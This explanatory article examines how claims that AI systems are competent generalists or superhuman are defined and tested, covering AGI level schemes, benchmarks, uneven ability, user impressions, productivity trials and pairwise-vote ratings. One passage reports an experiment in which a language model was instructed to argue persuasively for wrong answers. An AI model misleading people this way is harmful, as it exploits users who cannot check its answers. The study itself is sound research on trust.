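# Competent generalist or superhuman? How claims about AI ability are tested, and why impressions do not settle them

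## What "competent" and "superhuman" mean

Claims about what an artificial intelligence system can do usually compare it with people. A developer may say that a model performs like a graduate student, a practising lawyer or "a human expert", or that it outperforms them all. Two such claims are easy to confuse. A *competent generalist* does a wide range of tasks about as well as a capable person, but does not outperform the specialists in each field. A *superhuman* system does better than the best humans on a stated task under stated conditions. Its superiority is narrow if it holds for a few tasks and general if it holds for most. The disputed claims are mostly about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and that people now use both for conversation and as agents that operate software by themselves.

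Suppose one AI system matches a capable professional in every field, drafting a lease like a sound property lawyer and reading a blood test like an ordinary family doctor, while another beats the best living specialist in each. Both would do about equally well at rewording a letter to a landlord, finding the error in a spreadsheet formula, or explaining what a mortgage offer commits the borrower to, because a capable professional already gets these things right and there is little left to improve. The second system would give noticeably better answers only where capable professionals fail or where the best specialist does visibly better than a sound one, as with an illness that three clinics have missed, and most people seldom send requests like that.

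### Levels of depth and breadth

Most attempts to define these terms rely on the idea of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the field's loose name for a machine with roughly a person's general ability. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by depth, meaning how well they perform compared with people, and by breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which they reach that level. The researchers, at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, chose their examples in September 2023.

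| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT as of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly | none in 2023 |
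| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | none in 2023 |

The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate writers. A general rating sets a minimum. A "Competent AGI" must reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and it may be superhuman at some of them. "Levels of AGI" doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most", but it predicts a very high share, though probably not all. The paper departs from its own standard once, when it rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. That compares the system with the public rather than with illustrators.

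This scheme classifies breadth only as narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead. Their objection has some merit, since today's language models do far more than one clearly scoped set of tasks but may still not cover most tasks.

Morris and colleagues place older definitions of AGI at very different levels of their scale. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a threshold he has more recently called "Minimal AGI". That corresponds to Level 2. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues place at Level 4. They place the view that the language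 models of 2023 were already AGI at Level 1. "We have AGI" can therefore refer to performance anywhere from slightly better than an unskilled person's to that of the top 1% of practitioners.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately set their standard near the lower end. They define AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they reject the pooled knowledge of all such adults as a standard, calling it a superhuman aggregate. They take ten abilities from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, give each up to 10 points, and adapt human test batteries to measure them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Because each ability is capped at 10 points,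 the score measures how far a system is from competence but not how far it is beyond it. A system that outdid every living mathematician would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5 did.

At the other end of the scale is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in practically every field people care about. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar. It requires an artificial superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they cannot win by first building a superintelligence of their own.

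The generalist imagined above does not clearly belong at either of these extremes. No person is a sound lawyer, doctor and engineer at once. Genewein and colleagues grant that a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but never above it, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. A system can therefore exceed every individual human in breadth while losing to a specialist in every field. But it would not outperform a firm that employs one specialist in each field.

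### What a claim of superiority has to state

A claim that an AI system is "superhuman" can be tested only if it specifies the task, the reference group, the conditions (time, tools and cost), and whether average, best or worst performance counts. Claims about chess programs meet this standard, but few others do. In chess, the rules define the task, rated players are the reference group, a clock sets the conditions, and the average is measured over many games. The best human players have ratings a little above 2,800, and the best programs about 3,700. With that gap, the program's expected score under the rating formula is more than 99% of the points.

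The task matters because even a small change to it may eliminate a system's superiority. A strong chess program cannot play a variant with different rules until someone adapts it, whereas a grandmaster would play the variant decently the same day.

A system's rank depends on the reference group. CheXNet, a 2017 program, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than three of the four radiologists in its study. That puts it in the top 1% of the general public, since fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, but around the 75th percentile of radiologists, based on a sample of four. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, concluding that "human level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. That seems too strong. These differences are a reason to name the group, and once someone has named it, the comparison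 is an ordinary measurement.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It scores a system on each of ten mental faculties by the percentage of that sample the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. The paper warns that even the 99th-percentile result would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. A sample of a thousand adults may well include no research mathematician, so a very high percentile is good evidence of competence but weak evidence of how the system compares with the best humans.

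Test conditions can change a result as much as the choice of comparison group. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the standard test setup and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, described even the higher score as effectively "human parity" in a statement in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Cost is another such condition. In late 2024, an OpenAI model called o3 tried every puzzle in an earlier ARC test 1,024 times and scored 87.5%, against about 64% for the average online crowd worker. It cost roughly $3,000 per puzzle, while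 a person would have cost about $5.

Repeated tries also raise the question of which result counts. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeds on 88.0% of tasks with one try and 99.2% with up to four. The higher figure is relevant to a team that needs only one success and can recognise it. Neither figure is the right one for a team that needs every attempt to succeed. If the attempts are independent, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts is between 60% and 88%. OpenAI's published scores are also the highest across all the effort settings it ran.

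A definition can spell out all of this. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares an agent with teams of human experts, or with the best existing automated systems, under identical constraints that include a cap on price. For each family of tasks it computes a margin:

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the agent's work and of the experts', $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference from task to task, and $n$ is the number of tasks. The agent counts as superior in a family if the margin $m$ reaches about 2, and its coverage is the share of families in which it is superior. This is much better than an adjective, but the margin measures how sure one can be of a lead, not how large the lead is. The agent needs a lead of 0.4 standard deviations to pass with 25 tasks, but only 0.1 with 400. And since $q_A$ is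 an average, an agent can pass while failing badly on a few tasks that every expert would get right.

Even with the conditions settled, "better" can mean more than one thing. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive, yet Morris and colleagues classify calculator software as Level 0, "No AI". A writer who could produce a passable 2,000-word report on any subject in ten seconds would have more breadth than any journalist and work roughly a thousand times faster. Under the definition in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building superintelligence, outperforming people can mean exceeding them in generality, quality or speed, so both the calculator and the writer qualify in at least one respect. Burnell and colleagues prefer to measure speed separately from ability, partly because speed depends on hardware and network connections.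 That separation is useful because a thousand passable reports don't amount to one outstanding report unless someone can pick out the best with little effort, which is feasible for a program that comes with tests but much harder for an essay.

### Uneven ability

People who can do a hard task can usually do easier, related ones, so a single impressive answer from a person is evidence of broader ability. This inference often fails for AI systems, which outperform experts at some tasks and do badly at others that most people find easy. Researchers call this pattern jaggedness. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, traces the term to the researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024 and, before that, to a 2023 paper on a "jagged technological frontier". That paper reported a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others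 that looked similar.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures the pattern by subtracting the human average from a model's score on a task and dividing by the human standard deviation. On AIME, a mathematics contest, human entrants averaged 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the mean, or about the top 3%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the same model scored 41%, or about the bottom 16%. Morris and colleagues use the two tests as an illustration and do not endorse either. The two human groups also differ, since AIME entrants are strong secondary-school mathematicians and the puzzle-solvers were ordinary adults. The contest could not show that a model is superhuman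 at mathematics, because a perfect score is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and some people achieve it.

New models can quickly improve on tasks where earlier ones did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model in the series, scored 75% on the puzzles, and OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 98.5%. But performance is still uneven. Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI groups under professional work. OpenAI lists no human score alongside either result, so they don't show whether Astra is better or worse than people on these tests.

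One system can be both a competent generalist and superhuman because its abilities are uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues describe general ability as a floor from which spikes rise. If the floor is at the level of a capable adult and some of the spikes pass the best specialists, "competent generalist" describes the floor and "superhuman" describes the spikes, so two people who quote different test results at each other may not disagree. A single overall score hides this unevenness. GPT-5's 57 points under Hendrycks's definition are an ordinary sum of ten scores, so strength in mathematics makes up for the zero for memory storage. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together before taking the root, so the same zero would bring the overall score to zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore recalculates the scores under a range of averaging rules. Users also cannot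 tell in advance where a model will fail, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that this can make even a model that is very good on average hard to use productively.

### Who claims what in 2026

The year's most prominent claim came with the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. In a longer interview, Brockman said "I do think we're there". In support, OpenAI cites the model's breadth, with leading results in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and its help in proving new results about the gaps between prime numbers.

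It is hard to say which level of ability Brockman's claim amounts to. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compares it with the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which Brockman would be claiming something near the top of the scale in most paid work. OpenAI's own table, which lists 41.4% for AutomationBench, hardly establishes that. Under Legg's definition he would be claiming only competence, which is much easier to believe. Brockman chose neither definition, and at the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The AGI Society objects that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who declared in the same month that "AGI has arrived", named a definition, a test or a threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes judging such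 claims against the reference group they name. It finds that the systems tested in 2025 fall short of a well-educated adult, because a system has to match such an adult across the whole range of abilities. Astra is newer than those systems, so this finding does not settle whether it also falls short.

The newsletter Latent Space, an early user of Astra, made a more modest comparison. After putting more than 20 billion tokens (word fragments) through the model, it compared Astra's handling of training runs to work one would pay a junior AI engineer to do. By this account, Astra does competent work, and its advantages over a person are price (about $100 for two days, against $200 to $1,000 a day for a person) and numbers, with 20 to 50 copies often working at once.

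The word "superhuman" comes from Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, who write that current models are "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". They don't call these models AGI because a system must reach the human median on most cognitive tasks to qualify, however well it does on the rest. They list proofs and large software projects among the things today's models can already produce. They argue that the first AGI will therefore be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

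Karthik Duraisamy, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, looked at much the same profile in February and called it AGI. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, admits to having been wrong to doubt it, and holds that models do some cognitive tasks at the level of experts and still fail at others. Drawing on a paper in *Nature*, Duraisamy argues that a machine should not have to meet a standard that people do not: nobody expects a physicist to equal Einstein, and few people have perfect depth even in their own specialty. Duraisamy claims no more than expert level for the models' best work, while Genewein and colleagues call the models superhuman but deny that they are AGI.

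## Impressions from ordinary use

People deciding whether a model is a competent generalist or superhuman usually start from their own experience. They have asked an assistant for a few hundred things, and they judge its ability by the handful of answers they remember. This experience is good evidence that the system is useful, but much weaker evidence of whether it is a competent generalist or something better.

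### How few requests separate two systems

Suppose someone sends the same 100 requests to a competent system and to a superhuman one. Ninety-five are routine, and both systems handle them well. The other five are hard. The competent system solves 30% of hard requests and the superhuman one solves 80%, including (to keep things simple) everything the competent one solves. The user can verify only 40% of the hard answers, since checking the rest would take knowledge or time that the user doesn't have. The expected number of requests on which the user sees one system succeed and the other fail is

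$$100 \times 0.05 \times (0.80 - 0.30) \times 0.40 = 1$$

Over 100 requests, a user would see an average of about one difference between the two systems, and roughly a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) would see none.

Few people run every request through two systems, so most judge the one they use by the mistakes and successes they happen to see. On the same assumptions, about one in five users of the competent system would notice no mistakes on hard requests, while about one in three users of the superhuman system would notice at least one. Many of these users would honestly report that the competent system is superhuman or that the superhuman one is merely competent.

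These numbers are invented, and the 40% is probably generous. The hard answers a user can verify tend to be the easier ones, where the two systems differ less. A research chemist who asks about chemistry all day might make 30 hard requests in 100 and be able to check 90% of the answers. The same formula then gives 13.5 visible differences instead of one.

### Answers the user cannot check

When people cannot check an answer, they judge it by how it reads. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, chosen because people get only about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every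 time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how far participants still followed the model.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no difference. Four wrong answers in a row had not made these participants more suspicious. People learned how good the assistant was from the feedback and hardly at all from the conversation. The set-up is harsher than ordinary use, since commercial assistants aren't instructed to argue for falsehoods.

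People can also mistake length for correctness. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people saw a model's answers and judged how likely each was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. (For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.) The researchers measured this ability with AUC, the probability that someone gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. They scored about 0.59 with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78,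 so they contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong that people did not get from the explanations.

GPT-3.5 and the other models in that study are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. But the finding is about readers who don't know the subject, and better models don't give them that knowledge. If a system were superhuman, nearly everyone reading its hardest answers would also lack the relevant knowledge.

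People don't lose trust in a system over mistakes they don't notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who spotted an error in a model's reasoning gave it an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed the error gave 3.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 3.23 that people gave to sound reasoning.

### Expectations and memorable answers

People's opinions of a model after using it depend partly on what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six models and had them read a page that either described it correctly or presented it as a stronger or weaker model. Before using the model, people who had read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read the deflated one. They then used it to recreate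 an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms. The gap in ratings was smaller after these three tasks, but it remained.

The quality of people's work depended on which model they really had, and the description made no detectable difference. Whether the model had met a person's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades agreed only loosely with those of human raters, who agreed just as loosely with one another. Such noisy grades could hide a modest link between quality and opinion, although they were good enough to pick out the stronger models. Someone who first opened GPT-6 Astra after hearing "Welcome to the AGI era" probably started with a high rating, whether or not the model deserved it.

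A single answer can also change what people expect of a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 cases in which someone saw how a model answered one question and then reconsidered whether it would get another right. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. They were more likely to do so after a wrong answer than a right one, with estimated probabilities of 0.46 and 0.32 from a statistical model fitted to the data.

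People also generalised as they would about another person. After seeing Llama 2, a model from 2023, work out an economic quantity correctly, they became more confident that it could do a simple sum, which it got wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary. Because an AI's abilities are uneven, users may expect too much of it elsewhere after seeing a brilliant proof, or dismiss the proof as a fluke after seeing it miscount the letters in a word.

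The best direct test gives little support to the idea that silly mistakes do the most damage to a model's reputation. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams that paid 50 cents each if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

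Two details limit what this says about ordinary use. Participants saw a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, which no one gets in daily life, and such a summary may well make any single blunder less memorable. They also reacted weakly to the summary. Someone who treated the demonstrated error rate as the true one and maximised expected earnings would have bid 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents.

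### Why progress can feel like a plateau

If users are poor judges of answers above their own level, they should also find it hard to notice when a model improves further. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke starts from conversations between people. He argues that you can easily tell when someone is less clever than you, because they lose the thread or contradict themselves, but it is much harder to tell when they are cleverer. Something they say may confuse you, but so does nonsense, and clever people are easy to follow most of the time.

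Goedecke applies this to successive models. GPT-3.5 was plainly less clever than most of its users, GPT-4 was about as clever as an average person in its best subjects, and GPT-5, in Goedecke's view, is cleverer than the average person in most subjects. A user of these models sees rapid improvement until a model matches the user's own ability, and then sees almost none, even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

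Chess provides an analogy. Goedecke, who is not a strong player, would lose to a program from the early 1980s. Without an objective measure of chess ability, programs would have appeared to such a player to stop improving around then, because every later one also wins. But modern programs have about twice the rating.

Goedecke claims only that steady improvement would feel like a plateau to users. This is a good explanation of how progress could be invisible, but it is not evidence that progress is happening, because a real plateau would feel the same. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose one user's model stopped improving just after it surpassed them, while another's has improved tenfold since surpassing them. Both users see answers that look fine and that they cannot fault, so the feeling of a plateau is about equally likely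 in either case and should not change anyone's mind much. The critic Gary Marcus, who Goedecke says declared after several releases that progress had hit a wall, would need better grounds than that the new model feels like the old one. An enthusiast who thinks the model has become too clever for its users to appreciate would also need better grounds.

The chess comparison also overlooks that chess is unusually easy to judge. A player who loses a game knows it, but the user of a language model may never find out whether a legal argument was sound. Ordinary conversation has no equivalent to playing two chess programs against each other, where anyone can see the result without understanding the moves. Programmers could measure progress this way long after the programs had surpassed every human.

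A model's ability varies from task to task, which complicates the argument. Users should stop noticing progress only on tasks where the model has surpassed them. Where they can still see its mistakes, they should also be able to see it improve. So a user who sees the same mistakes persist from one release to the next has evidence of a plateau, but only on those tasks.

### Felt speed and measured speed

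Speed should be easier to judge than cleverness because it can be timed. The best-known test of whether people judge it correctly is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks, about two hours each, on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. For each task, a virtual coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

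| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| The programmers' own forecast | 24% less |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a job that takes an hour without AI, the programmers thought they were finishing in 48 minutes with it, but they were taking about 71. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it), so they could tell which jobs were long. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds.

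Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said the work took less effort, which could explain why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear.

The trial tested how well users judge AI's effect on their own work, and skilled people working in their own field got the direction of the effect wrong. It doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general, because the participants knew their projects extremely well and needed little help, and the projects were large, with high standards. With 16 participants, the measurement is also imprecise, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. The trial doesn't measure how capable the models were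 either, since even a brilliant newcomer might hinder a project with a million lines of code and many unwritten rules.

The tools have improved since, and newer models probably do save time. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. Those ten were now 18% faster with AI and the newcomers 4% faster, although both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true effect is larger, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand, and AI presumably helps most on those tasks. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes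 that recent models bring "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

People seem to have some idea of where AI will help, even when they misjudge by how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the follow-up data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmer had predicted a large gain before the coin flip.

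Self-reports have meanwhile become much more enthusiastic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median answers about how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR gives several reasons to doubt these figures. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people gave figures of ten times or more on at least two questions, and in the two cases where METR could examine the work, it was confident that they were overstating. The survey and the trials cover different people and tasks, so one can't simply subtract one figure from the other. But a reported threefold speed-up is weak evidence of a real one, and even weaker evidence of what the model could do by itself.

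### Vibe-testing

Many users know that casual impressions mislead, so they try to be a little more systematic by giving every new model the same few favourite prompts, a practice known as *vibe-testing*. The programmer Simon Willison asks each one to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 users, nearly all of them technical. Of these, 82% said they had vibe-tested models, and 86% said a model had felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores implied. Respondents mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared answers side by side. Their most common criterion was correctness (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and fit with the way they work (41%).

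These criteria can easily outweigh differences in ability. Itzhak and colleagues automated vibe-testing by having language models compare two answers to a short programming problem from the standpoint of a particular kind of user. If only one answer works, it wins. Otherwise the judges decide on clarity, tone and similar qualities. One test compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same company. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the problems when the judges took a beginner's standpoint and 91% when they took an advanced developer's. Correctness doesn't depend on who is reading, so style must have decided at least 88% of the problems. GPT-5.1 tended to give terse solutions, while the smaller model wrote like a tutor. The problems were too easy to show which model was better at programming.

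Rewriting the problems in the way a beginner might phrase them raised GPT-5.1's share from 3% to 77%, while with neutral paraphrases it was 6%. The prompt therefore matters as much as the reader. It is unclear how far real users would agree with the automated judges, because human raters and the judges agreed poorly on the rewritten problems.

Vibe tests are also unstable when they involve few comparisons. *It's so easy to fool yourself* describes one person's rankings of four models by their slogans promoting journaling. At a glance, this person liked Grok 3's slogans best and GPT-4.5's least. After judging more than 30 random pairs of slogans, they ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and Grok 3 last. After more than 50, the order had exactly reversed, with Grok 3 first and Claude last. Changing taste may have contributed, but chance alone would be enough to explain the reversal. Fifty pairs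 among four models give each model about 25 comparisons, so a model of average appeal could easily win anywhere from 30% to 70% of them. Websites that pool votes from many users reduce this noise, but not the preference for a pleasing style.

Goedecke also objects that favourite prompts stop working as models improve. Models now solve simple riddles about a ball in a box, and the trick questions they still get wrong reveal little about their general strength. Similarly, if one model draws the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it is hard to say which is more capable.

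### When an impression is good evidence

Experienced users do still notice things that tests miss. They bring unpublished tasks, so the answers can't have been in a model's training data. They also use models for work that few good tests cover. Ethan Mollick points out in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* that the most robust benchmarks cover mathematics, science, reasoning and code, while there are few for writing, business advice or empathy. Mollick asked four models for a paragraph about someone who has 47 words left to speak in their life. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the words. GPT-5 counted correctly, but its metaphors overwhelmed the story. Anyone who reads a lot of fiction can see the second problem, but few benchmarks would record it.

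Using a model for longer also helps people judge it. When GPT-5 came out, the general view was that it was disappointing. Three months later, Goedecke had come to prefer its coding version to rival models because it got more of the hard problems right. Goedecke gives the model a task while doing the same task by hand, which takes time but ensures that Goedecke understands the problem well enough to judge the answer. Specialists' experience can also be a reason to doubt a test, as when physicists found models more useful than the models' low scores implied.

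The studies above suggest four conditions that separate impressions like these from ordinary ones. The user should work in their own field, where hard requests are common and they can recognise a good answer. They should check the answers against something other than whether they seem plausible, such as a program that runs or a measurement, since the participants in Jones's experiments learned nothing without feedback. They shouldn't know which model they are using. Morabito and colleagues recommend this for any evaluation that relies on users' judgment, and a colleague can arrange it by pasting in the answers of two systems under the letters A and B (although a regular user may recognise a model by its style). Finally, they should write down beforehand what they expect the system to get right, since METR could measure how far off its programmers were only because they had recorded their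 forecasts and estimates.

Under these conditions, a user needs only a few answers to tell the two systems apart. In the example at the start, the competent system solved 30% of hard requests and the superhuman one 80%. Suppose the user checks ten hard answers and judges the system superhuman if at least six are right. The competent system would pass about 5% of the time, and the superhuman one would fail about 3% of the time. The ordinary user, who can check two hard answers in every 100 requests, would need 500 requests to collect those ten and would have to keep count throughout. The chemist would need fewer than 40 requests.

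Few published impressions meet all four conditions. The Latent Space comparison of GPT-6 Astra to a junior AI engineer does better than most, because the writers know the work and a training run produces measurable results. But they knew which model they were using and had early access to it.

A careful specialist who checks ten answers can show that a system solves problems on which a competent practitioner would usually fail, or that it regularly beats the specialist, but not whether it beats the best person in the field. To test that, the specialist would need problems that person had already failed to solve, and a way to check the answers that doesn't depend on being able to find them.

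## Judges comparing two pieces of work

A simple improvement on one person's impressions is to show many judges pairs of work from many tasks, without saying who made them, and ask which is better. Members of the public compare answers from two AI systems this way, and professionals compare an AI system's work with a colleague's. These comparisons usually rank systems correctly, but they are worse at measuring how far ahead the best one is, which matters more for telling a competent system from a superhuman one.

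### From votes to ratings

The largest public comparison takes place on Arena, a free website that opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers labelled A and B, and may continue the conversation before voting for one of them, declaring a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. By early 2025 the site had collected more than 3 million votes.

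Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that describes each contestant's strength by a single number. On the Elo scale familiar from chess, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, a lead of 100 points gives the stronger side 64%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%. A program then searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. This works even for models that have never met: if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. Arena began with Elo's original procedure, which adjusts the ratings after every game. That suits chess players, whose strength changes, but a fixed model doesn't change, so it makes more sense to fit all the votes at once.

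Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions the same. Since no person competes on Arena, a rating of 1,500 can't be used to tell whether a model is above or below any human.

The ratings also lose some of what voters report. The site's early published code counted "tie" and "both are bad" alike, as half a win for each model, so two excellent answers had the same effect as two useless ones. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters' standards have also risen, which can be tested because many models on Arena are fixed versions that people have kept judging for months. If standards rise, a model may satisfy fewer people than it did a year ago without having become worse. The ratings need not change, though, since voters are presumably pickier about both answers.

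### How guessing hides a lead

Suppose a superhuman system deserves to win 90% of its comparisons with a competent one. Its true lead is then $400 \log_{10}(0.9/0.1)$, or about 382 points. But suppose voters can tell which answer is better in only 20% of cases and guess in the rest. The better system wins

$$0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.58$$

of the votes, which corresponds to a lead of only about 56 points. Most of the gap has disappeared, although no voter favoured either system.

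A system that deserved to win every comparison would still get only 60% of these voters' choices, so no system could appear more than about 70 rating points ahead.

More votes don't solve this problem. A few hundred are enough to show that a 58% win rate differs from an even split, so the better system will almost certainly rank higher. After that, extra votes only measure the 56-point gap more precisely.

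The 20% is an assumption, and for the models of 2023 it would have been far too low. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's founders, reported that ordinary voters agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. But those comparisons were between GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models, and much weaker ones. Today's leading models all answer most everyday prompts well, so voters probably find it harder to tell them apart, for the same reasons that single users do. A 50-point lead on Arena could therefore reflect a small difference that voters see clearly or a large one that they mostly miss.

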